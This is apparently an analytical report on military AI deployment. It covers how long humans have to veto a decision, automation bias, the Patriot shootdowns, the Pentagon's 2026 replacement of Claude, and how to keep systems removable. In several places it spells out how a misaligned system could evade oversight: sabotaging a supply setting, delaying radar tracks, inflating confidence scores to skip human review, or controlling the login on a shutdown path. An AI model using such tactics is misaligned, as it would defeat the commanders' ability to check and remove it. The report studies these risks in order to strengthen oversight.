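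Whether a human has to approve the fuel change depends on how somebody has classified it. A missile's guidance code is obviously critical to safety, but a default setting in a supply program looks routine, even though a unit without fuel may not survive. The change would still need a review for logical errors, but a reviewer might reasonably assume that the seven-day setting was a deliberate policy.

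Even imperfect review makes deliberate sabotage risky. If reviewers catch nine out of ten harmful changes and an AI system submits ten, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%. But the reviewers are almost certain to catch some of the others, which gives them a reason to recheck everything the system has written. However, they may treat each one as an ordinary bug, since AI systems and human programmers both produce plenty of those. Review is also weaker if the model that wrote the code helps to test it.

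Maintenance creates a more lasting dependence. If an AI system writes a supply program and makes every repair to it for five years, the engineers who could have taken over may no longer understand how it works. T then grows for both the supply program and the AI system that maintains it. Operators who want to remove the AI system have to consider how they would repair its programs the next time one fails.

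### How far people could do the work by hand

Logistics involves more people than most military work, and it usually allows more time than air defence, where crews may have seconds to respond to a missile. A clerk can count the tyres in a warehouse and telephone the next base to ask for more. F-35 crews used spreadsheets to keep flying. Soldiers who get no useful answer from the Army's maintenance assistant can reach a civilian expert by video.

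The Defense Logistics Agency also intends to keep its staff. Goulait (2026), in *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*, quotes Major General Stephanie Howard, who leads the agency's AI effort, telling nervous staff that "yes, we want your expertise". She says AI agents will free them from routine work rather than remove their jobs.

A rough calculation suggests that manual ordering is feasible. If a person needed 15 minutes for each of the 10,000 daily orders, the agency would need 2,500 hours of work a day, or a little over 300 people on eight-hour shifts. Replacing the bots might be harder. In *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*, Mahoney (2026) reports Roberts as saying that automated bots can do the work of more than a dozen employees. If each of the agency's 200 or so bots did that much, which is probably an overestimate, replacing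 them all would take about 2,400 people. In an emergency, staff could process orders for fuel and ammunition before those for office furniture.

Armed forces have another reason to keep these skills. Roberts warned that enemies could disable AI tools by cutting their connections. Training a unit to order parts without a network prepares it both for such an attack and for doing without a misaligned system, so planners can justify the training even if they think misalignment is unlikely.

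For these reasons, an AI system probably has less leverage in logistics than in air defence, at least over days or weeks, but that difference could shrink over years. Howard says staff have had to check several systems to find out what is in the agency's warehouses. The agency is now pulling all its data into one platform that will show every item down to the bin, and she imagines AI agents in the background flagging what needs attention. This should save a lot of time, but with only one record, staff can no longer spot an error by noticing that two records disagree. If the platform also becomes the only record of which bin holds which part, people working without it would have to search the shelves.

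The Army may also need fewer people to move supplies. Major General Gavin Gardner, who commands its supply forces in the Pacific, would eventually like 30 to 100 medium-sized autonomous vessels in the region, based in ports from Korea to Australia. American maritime law still sets minimum crews, and he wants the rules changed so that uncrewed boats can enter port. If the software sends a crewed boat to the wrong island, a commander can radio the captain to turn round. To redirect an uncrewed boat, she needs a method that doesn't depend on the same software.

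## Speed and the time left for human decisions

A commander may have hours to turn round a supply boat heading for the wrong island, but a crew defending that island against missiles may have less than two minutes to respond. Even if the crew has full authority to overrule its machine, it may not have time to do so.

### The veto-time condition

A human veto works only if someone can notice a problem, judge it and act before the machine's decision takes effect. If these steps take n, j and a seconds, and the effect comes after E seconds, the veto needs

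n + j + a < E

As an illustration, suppose a missile flies at 300 metres a second and radar first detects it at 30 kilometres, so it arrives in 100 seconds. If 20 such tracks appear at once (a track is the radar's record of one moving object) and one person needs 10 seconds to review each, she can review only ten in that time. The other ten go unanswered unless the AI system decides about them.

An operator who has 100 seconds to check 20 targets, at 10 seconds each, can check at most ten. If an interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach its target, and she takes 20 seconds to realise that an attack has begun, she has 60 seconds left and can check six. Four people sharing the work could check all 20, but adding people doesn't help when the time is too short for a single check. A missile that flies at 900 metres a second and first appears at 18 kilometres arrives in 20 seconds. The interceptor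 needs all 20 seconds to reach its target, which leaves no time for a person to check anything.

The default setting determines what happens to the tracks nobody checks. If Patriot needs an operator's permission to fire, unchecked missiles get through, but in automatic mode it may shoot down an unchecked friendly aircraft. A crew that expects a heavy attack has a strong reason to choose automatic mode.

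A misaligned system could also shorten the reviewer's time by displaying the tracks late. A 40-second delay would leave her time for two checks instead of six, and she would probably blame the radar. Removing the system during the attack would not work, because any fallback that takes longer than 100 seconds to start would be too late, so the crew would have to tolerate almost any fault until the attack was over.

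### Patriot in 2003

The best-documented case of this problem is the Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Patriot, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system designed to defend against nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army fielded it in 1984 with guidance not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because engagements with ballistic missiles were too fast and complex for people to control directly. In Hawley's view, the Army trusted the mode too much after that war. It then cut its crews' training and experience.

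In 2003 the Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado jet after classifying it as a missile that homes in on radars. Crews had permission to fire at such missiles in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby.

The second shootdown happened under this new procedure. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant the crews to prepare, but the system was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it. The two incidents killed three aircrew.

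The standby procedure left a decision to people, but the officer who made it didn't know, or didn't remember, that it was the decision to fire. The veto-time condition assumes that the person understands what each control does, so more time might not have helped here. An Army board wanted the officer reprimanded for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crew had done what the Army trained it to do.

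Patriot's error rate was low per coalition sortie but high per engagement. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot's two mistaken engagements amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they were 18% of its 11 engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. When real targets are rare, even a very accurate system can be wrong in a large share of its engagements.

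The Board blamed the shootdowns on too much trust in the machine, equipment that was poor at telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and weak communication links that left batteries isolated. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) includes the shootdowns among four cases meant to show how flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the loss of the Tornado, though other systems might have prevented it if they had worked.

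After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask. Hawley writes that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", and Patriot did not fire again during the invasion. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

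Commanders restricted Patriot in the middle of an invasion, even though it had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and none of those missiles did any damage. This is good evidence that there are limits to what commanders at war will accept from a system they depend on.

But they could do so at little risk, because nine missiles in a month is a light attack and the coalition soon controlled the air. In the removal-cost model, v was therefore small. The fault was also obvious, since it had destroyed two aircraft. After the first shootdown, commanders had chosen a compromise that kept the system running, and they might well have looked for another after the second if Iraq had been firing nine missiles an hour. The Board recommended more control for operators, but it also wrote that heavy missile attacks would need the largely automatic design.

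### Keeping watch over a machine

After the shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very bad at watching a machine that almost always works. They notice problems late, take longer to regain control, and gradually lose the skills they would then need. In the veto-time condition, n, j and a all grow as the system improves. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

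An organisation can influence how much its operators trust a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot air-defence system with Aegis, the Navy's system for ships. The Army's training and procedures favoured trusting the machine, while the Navy's favoured trusting the human.

The Navy's approach has also failed, and a crew that distrusts its system can be as dangerous as one that trusts it blindly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which used Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) reports that investigators found the system had worked as designed and that operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress.

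### Experiments on automation bias

For years there was little experimental evidence on whether people making military decisions trust machines too much. The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was fully tested or still in testing, and whether it was right.

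In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, people changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little more, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as overconfidence among beginners. But the rate includes changes to right answers as well as wrong ones, so it measures reliance on the AI, which is often sensible.

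A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds where the advice was right. In rounds where it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for other differences. Horowitz told Defense One that this suggests training against automation bias could work.

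The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this is probably much too high. According to the paper, the analysis covers only advice that contradicted the first answer. But it includes 516 cadet trials, and cadets received AI advice of any kind in about 519 of the easier rounds (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%). If these are the same rounds, the 45% includes many trials in which people answered correctly, received AI advice that agreed, and kept their answer.

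Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when it was still in testing. The Army wants cadets to respond to testing in this way, but doing so would give no protection against a misaligned system that had behaved well in its tests.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the most realistic study, found the opposite problem. It used a close replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike could harm many civilians. Features that explained the AI's reasoning reduced the aversion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published researchers' own account of what is probably one of the same experiments. Participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information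 from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, but more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias but warned against relying too heavily on one study.

If detail makes officers more willing to approve a strike, a faulty system that writes its own explanations may be able to win approval by writing longer ones. The published summaries don't report whether the extra detail helped people tell good recommendations from bad.

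Other studies disagree about how much people defer:

- Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated decisions about whether a figure was an enemy or a civilian. Participants reversed their judgments when a robot disagreed, though it was disagreeing at random.
- In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethics, many participants doubted that a machine could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. People may not notice or admit when they do.
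- The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* put people in realistic simulations and found that they may not give the AI's output any weight.

These experiments suggest that trained soldiers defer automatically less often than critics feared. They are much weaker evidence about a crew in its third week of using a system that has been right every day. In the aircraft experiments the advice was wrong about half the time, which would give anyone reason to be careful. Earlier research that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The aircraft task also couldn't detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. A misaligned system that withheld a warning would depend on that kind of error.

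The evidence on speed itself is thin. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people relied on the AI slightly more in harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points, but those rounds had both less time and more hidden features. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that automation bias is strongest in the conditions that make autonomy necessary. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a medical experiment in which people examined tissue images with AI help, partly supports this. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make its effects worse. It would take a test with missile crews to know whether the same holds for them.

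### Competition with an enemy

Fear of falling behind an enemy puts pressure on every decision, including whether to stop and fix a system, while a missile's flight time limits the time for only one. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, describes how advocates of AI decision support use Boyd's OODA loop, which emphasizes deciding faster than the enemy, to argue for adopting these systems.

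Competition raises the removal cost. Let c be the extra loss each day if the enemy exploits the gap. Then

R = (v + c)T + K

If the headquarters with no fallback expects the enemy to gain 5 units a day during its 20-day pause, R rises from 250 to 350, and with 50 days of the campaign left it tolerates 7 units of harm a day instead of 5. The headquarters with a practised fallback gives the enemy only five days to exploit, so the harm it tolerates rises by less, from 0.4 to 0.9 units a day.

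The relevant c is the one commanders expect, which may be wrong. An enemy whose systems are failing may be unable to attack. If both sides paused for repairs, neither would gain an advantage, but they can't see whether the other has stopped.

Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's early policies on autonomous systems, expects a similar cycle in the choice of weapons. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), he argues that swarms of autonomous drones will overwhelm human defenders, and that the defending forces will respond by making their own weapons more autonomous. People will then have too much to supervise and "will be forced to trust the AI system". Yet he wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. He blames delays on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and resistance to change, and thinks the methods for checking AI systems need to catch up.

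Kreps reports that India fielded its Akashteer air-defence network in 2024 before its procedures were complete, and that Ukrainian developers updated the Delta battle-management system within days while units were using it to fight. Both countries had good reasons to hurry. A unit that receives new software every few days has little time to learn how each version fails, so j tends to rise.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, extend the argument to civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving smaller states. They describe three ways in which such conflicts could make it easier for people to lose control of AI:

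1. A government that is short of time and resources may deploy a poorly aligned system because making it safer would cost speed or capability.
2. A long war may wear down its administration until it gives AI systems the access and authority that officials used to have.
3. Leaders who believe that an early lead in AI will be decisive may make commitments that are hard to reverse, and inspectors may be unable to see a fault, trace it to the AI or reach the system safely.

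The second and third affect leverage most directly. When a system replaces officials who have been killed or sent to the front, T grows because nobody is left to take the work back. K also grows once a state builds its communications and procedures around the system.

Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper and decline to put numbers on it. They don't know whether safer systems will be slower or less capable, or how many leaders believe in a decisive early advantage. War might make leaders more cautious about unpredictable machines, and AI might strengthen a weak government by improving its records and reducing corruption. They are also unsure whether these smaller wars add much to the pressure that ordinary competition in AI would create anyway. The argument depends on smaller powers obtaining AI capable enough to be dangerous.

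People usually give too little weight to the possibility that war makes militaries more cautious. The restrictions on Patriot are an example, and the Israeli experiments suggest the same. But it is easier to be cautious about a new weapon, which a general can decline without losing any existing capability, than about a system that already runs the headquarters.

### Speed that physics forces and speed that commanders choose

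Automation can also give people more time. If the machine handles 14 of the 20 tracks in the earlier example because they are plainly ballistic missiles, the reviewer can spend her 60 seconds on the six doubtful ones, which might include a friendly aircraft. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues more generally that "in a perfect world" AI can take over technical detail and leave people more time for larger choices, such as whether a strike is lawful.

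People can also make some decisions before an attack, when they have days to think instead of seconds. A commander can close certain areas to automatic fire or set safe corridors for returning aircraft, a measure the Defense Science Board recommended after 2003. These decisions depend on how well she predicts the attack, but they may be no worse than a late veto from a tired operator.

Most military decisions have longer deadlines than missile defence, and many of those deadlines are ones that commanders set themselves.

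| Function | What sets the deadline | Forced or chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping ballistic missiles or a swarm | Flight time and number of attackers | Forced |
| Identifying an approaching aircraft | Its speed and distance | Partly forced |
| Striking a mobile launcher | When it fires or moves | Partly forced |
| Striking a building | The campaign plan | Mostly chosen |
| Planning tomorrow's flights | The daily planning cycle | Mostly chosen |
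| Moving supplies | How long stocks last | Chosen until stocks run low |

Hawley's account of Patriot supports the distinction between the first two rows. He accepts that defending against a mass ballistic missile attack requires a high level of automation, because the attack would overwhelm people. But his early studies of the system supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. The deadly choice in 2003 was to use a setting meant for missile attacks in skies full of friendly aircraft.

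In the forced cases, a system's leverage during an attack is close to absolute, and operators can't fall back on a slower human procedure. They need a second automated system that doesn't share the first one's faults, or shelters and fighter aircraft to limit the damage from a failure. Decision times in nuclear warning can be similarly short. A missile-defence system, however, has a narrow job, and a crew can test or replace it between attacks. Its leverage is therefore strong but intermittent, unlike that of a planning system that a headquarters uses all day.

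Elsewhere, commanders can recover much of their control by slowing down. A building will usually still be there tomorrow, so a force that struck a thousand targets in a day could have spread many of those strikes over a week. Slowing down gives the enemy time to hide and loses the surprise that is possible only in the first hours of a war. After those hours, it often means fewer strikes, a loss that a commander can weigh against the chance of catching a mistake.

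Software settings can hide the choice of how much humans review. Kreps proposes common rules under which forces could act at once on identifications an AI reports with high confidence, send medium-confidence ones to a person and collect more information on low-confidence ones. Common rules would be better than leaving each ally to set its own, as NATO members now do. But whoever sets the threshold for acting at once decides how many targets a human examines. If 600 of a day's 1,000 recommendations are above it, people review at most 400, and lowering the threshold a little could halve that number without anyone announcing a change of policy. A misaligned system could avoid review even with the threshold unchanged by reporting higher confidence. Staff can guard against this by reviewing a random sample of the high-confidence cases, if the commander gives them time.

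## What it takes to remove a system in service

Giving staff more time to review a system's work helps them find faults, but they may then have to remove the system. Systems usually get harder to remove the longer they are in service, and the decisions that make removal harder often look like good management at the time.

### Why removal gets harder

A headquarters that likes its planning system will probably want the same model to handle supply. Suppose each function is worth 10 units a day, and a fault in the shared model means removing it from both. The same engineers convert planning first and then supply, so planning is back after 20 days and supply after 40. The headquarters loses 10 × 20 + 10 × 40 = 600 units during the wait and another 50 for each changeover, or 700 in total. When the model did only the planning, the total was 250. With 50 days of the campaign left, the commander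 would now tolerate up to 14 units of harm a day before removing the model, instead of 5. The model's leverage has nearly tripled although its work has only doubled, because supply has to wait until the engineers have finished with planning.

Manual skills can disappear within a few years without anyone deciding to give them up, because officers often change posts every two or three years. If a headquarters stops training planners to schedule a day's flights by hand, the last officer who has done it may soon leave, and nobody who stays will know how to teach it.

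Data formats and workflows tie a force to a system less visibly. Staff learn to phrase requests to suit one model, and engineers write programs that depend on its output format. An equally capable replacement can fail at first because it lists aircraft by type when the next program can only read them listed by base. Hardly anyone keeps a full list of these adjustments, so finding them is part of the one-off cost K.

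Copies of a model also tend to fail together. When the first Ariane 5 rocket flew in 1996, its backup guidance computer ran the same software as the main one, and both shut down because of the same error within a fraction of a second. A commander who removes her planning system would normally ask a neighbouring headquarters for help, but if that headquarters runs a copy with the same fault, it needs help too.

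### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 provides the best public evidence on replacing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) in military use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The contract terms allowed the Pentagon to use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

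In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the one on autonomous killing, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough, and the one on surveillance, because it thought existing law did not address what AI makes possible.

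The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits at all. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the Pentagon as saying it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told the California court that Anthropic had wanted officers to call the company in real time if they needed an exception.

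On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for those, like the Pentagon, that already relied on them. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and made it formal on 3 March. Two days later a memo gave Pentagon organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems.

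The designation is severe. The law invoked in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the government normally applies the label to foreign companies.

Several civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week, while the Pentagon needed months. Any new model must pass security testing before it can run on military networks, which explains part of the difference, but much of it probably reflects how far the armed forces had built Claude into their work. Axios's *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) quotes a defence official who said that disentangling Claude would be a "huge pain in the ass". Palantir, which used Claude for its most sensitive military work, needed a new supplier. Capital Brief's *Defence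 tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, citing The Washington Post, reports that Claude stayed in use in the Iran campaign through Maven.

Contractors had trouble working out what they had to remove. Their trade associations told the California court of frozen partnerships, disrupted workflows and uncertainty over products that contained work done with Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services did not tell its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" until 2 March, after the president's order.

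The ban also had gaps. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a legal briefing, the Justice Department told the California court that the designation there did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers. They could also use it under a general licence to write software for a military national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. The Pentagon could therefore remove every copy of Claude and still receive new code that Claude had written. In April, according to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

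OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, though Scientific American reports that OpenAI then added surveillance limits like those Anthropic had wanted. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago". He added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to describe the change as a success. There are no public figures on how well the new models do the same work.

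### The court cases

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged its actions in two courts. The California court suspended the government's actions on 26 March. On 27 August it ruled for Anthropic on most of the company's claims, and found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

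The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). On 25 September the same judges upheld it by two to one (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). In Judge Gregory Katsas's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work.

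Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Seventeen former national security officials support the request, warning that the decision will "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider...*). The court appeared not to have decided on the request by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree.

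### How hard Claude was to replace

By Michael's timetable, the whole removal took about seven months. The Maven part took no more than four and a half months, if "months ago" means at least two. That is slow for a headquarters ten days into a campaign, but fast compared with the F-35's logistics system, which was still in use six years after the decision to replace it.

The Pentagon did not have to go without a model in the meantime, because Claude kept running while engineers connected its successors. The removal-cost formula assumed that a headquarters switches the old system off first and rebuilds afterwards. If it builds the replacement while the old system runs, it loses only the changeover cost K and the harm h that the old system does during the T days of overlap. With H days left, replacement is worthwhile when hH > K + hT, so the commander tolerates harm only up to

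K / (H − T)

For the headquarters with no fallback, that is 50 / (50 − 20), or about 1.7 units a day instead of 5. Phasing a system out therefore removes about two-thirds of its leverage, provided it behaves no worse during the phase-out. The Pentagon said it feared sabotage by the vendor, yet it kept Claude running during a war, so it presumably did not think the danger was immediate. A commander who suspects her system is hiding reports has much less reason to keep it for another 20 days.

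The Pentagon also had an easier job than a force that loses a whole platform, because it replaced only one model inside Maven and kept the platform's maps, data feeds and trained users.

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from. In September Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". Both statements can be true, because a rival model becomes a fallback only when its maker has security clearance, testers have approved it for classified networks and somebody has connected it to the software that officers use. Anthropic's clearance for top-secret work took 18 months.

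Anthropic's leverage turned out to be limited. The Pentagon had accepted its terms for two years, but when it had to choose, it replaced Claude. But Anthropic never fully tested the Pentagon's dependence on Claude, because it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor and did not threaten to withdraw Claude during operations.

None of this is evidence that an AI system acted for itself. People at Anthropic set the terms, people at the Pentagon rejected them, and there is no report that Claude resisted being replaced. The government conceded in California that Anthropic has no access to its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two judges at the hearing in Washington suggested that the unpredictability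 of AI tools and the government's distrust of the vendor were together enough to justify the designation. The Pentagon can resolve the distrust by changing vendors, but the replacement tools are also unpredictable.

### Replaceable parts and rival vendors

In a modular open architecture, parts connect through published interfaces, so engineers can replace one without rebuilding the others. American law has required major weapons programmes to use this approach, where practicable, since 2019. It lowers both T and K. But an interface standardises only the format of the data. Two models can both return a correctly formatted list of 40 ranked targets and disagree about which belongs at the top, so staff still have to learn how the new one behaves. The approach also helps little if a single company controls the platform that all the parts fit into.

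Having several vendors helps most when their models already share the daily work. According to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the June 2026 presidential memorandum on national security AI relies partly on bringing in rivals quickly. If one model plans two-thirds of the flights and another plans the rest, the second can take over within hours, though it may need more computers. If the second vendor has only a contract, most of T remains. Sharing the work also means that engineers have to connect and test everything twice, and that staff have fewer chances to learn each model's faults because each is used less.

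Systems from different vendors may still share the same faults. Their models are trained on much of the same public text with similar methods, which may help explain why Kim and colleagues found so much overlap in the errors of different companies' models. Older software had the same problem. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor, all to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

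Suppose each of three vendors' models has a 10% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are unrelated, the chance that all three models develop one is 0.1%. If half of each model's risk comes from something they share, such as a way of rewarding answers that evaluators like, the chance rises to about 5%, and adding a fourth vendor would barely reduce it. Shared infrastructure also makes simultaneous breakdowns more likely. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir and Amazon Web Services, and if its replacements run in the same data centres, one power failure can stop both Claude and its replacements.

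A force can also give different functions to unrelated models. If one model nominates targets and another assesses the damage, the commander can remove the first and still learn what her last strikes hit. The second model may also expose the first one's mistakes. This works only if each model gets its own evidence. A damage-assessment model that receives its images from the targeting model has only the images that model passes on. Forces bought systems like Maven to join everything together, and separating the functions gives up some of that benefit.

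### Stopping and restoring a system

Versions of Claude do not change after deployment. To replace one, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. This makes it fairly easy to keep an approved version and go back to it. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch* argues that before deployment, the government should secure the right to do both, along with the means to keep working if its relationship with the vendor fails.

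Freezing a version prevents an update from adding a fault in the middle of a campaign. Restoring an earlier version can undo such a fault in hours if staff have kept the old one ready to run. Neither helps if the fault was there from the start, as may happen when a model acquires a tendency in training that nobody notices. There can also be faults in the records the model reads. If the planning system has wrongly marked six reserve tankers as available, an older version that reads the same records will send them out again. Staff therefore need to restore the data as well, which loses whatever the system has correctly recorded since.

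A shutdown path should work without the system it is meant to stop. If the planning system also manages user accounts at the headquarters, an officer who tries to switch it off has to log in through software it controls. She needs a separate login, a network or power switch that people operate by hand, and colleagues who know where the switch is. Staff should also export the current flight plan every hour in a form they can read, so that crews in the air have a plan to follow after the shutdown.

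An enemy who gains access to such a path can stop the system at the worst moment, so the force has to guard it closely, but each added safeguard slows a legitimate shutdown. The path may not reach copies on drones that are out of radio contact, and it does not reduce v or T.

### Practising without the system

Armed forces already train for the loss of GPS, which almost everyone depends on. Its signals are weak and easy to jam, so soldiers still learn to use a map and compass, and American forces jam GPS in some of their own exercises. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, partly because of concern about attacks on GPS.

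GPS is accurate to a few metres. A navigator with a sextant can usually place a ship within a mile or two, which is good enough for crossing an ocean but not for guiding a bomb. A fallback for an AI system can likewise preserve the most important work without matching the system's performance. At the air headquarters, that might mean planning 80 flights a day by hand instead of several hundred, with rescue missions and air defence first. The comparison is weaker for intelligence, because no amount of training would let a small team search millions of images by hand at a useful speed.

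Trained people are also a poor fallback if they can't get the data. Officers who remember how to match tankers to aircraft still need to know which aircraft are fit to fly, and the AI system may hold the only record of that.

Regular exercises with the system switched off are the best way to find such gaps. The exercise director disconnects the planning system without warning the staff, then records how long they take to produce a usable plan and how many flights it contains. This gives the headquarters measured values for T and v instead of guesses. The director should also switch the system back on and measure how long it takes to catch up, since that is part of K.

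An exercise can be too easy. If staff know the date, they will print the aircraft list the night before. If the director disconnects only the screens, the same model may still be filtering the intelligence that planners use. A two-hour test won't show what happens on the third day, when people are tired and the last good data are out of date. A commander at war will rarely agree to a full switch-off, so she may have to test one function or one base at a time.

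### The price of spare capacity

The headquarters with a practised fallback plans by hand one day a week and loses 2 units each time, or about 14 over 50 days. Suppose the planners could otherwise have done work worth another 30 units. The headquarters then loses 44 units by maintaining the fallback, but the loss from removing the system falls from 250 units to 20. If that smaller loss is the only benefit, the fallback is worthwhile when the chance of a fault too serious to tolerate during the campaign is above 44/230, or about 19%.

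Few commanders would put the chance of serious misalignment that high. But the same planners are useful if an enemy cuts the network, a vendor withdraws its model, a government bans it or the software breaks. The chance that at least one of these happens is much higher. The fallback also makes smaller faults worth fixing, such as the tanker fault, which would otherwise do 150 units of harm over the campaign.

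A complete manual fallback for a system like Maven would need too many people. But if output is proportional to staff, 200 people could work at about a tenth of the pace of the 2003 targeting cell, which had about 2,000. That might be enough to handle the targets that can't wait.

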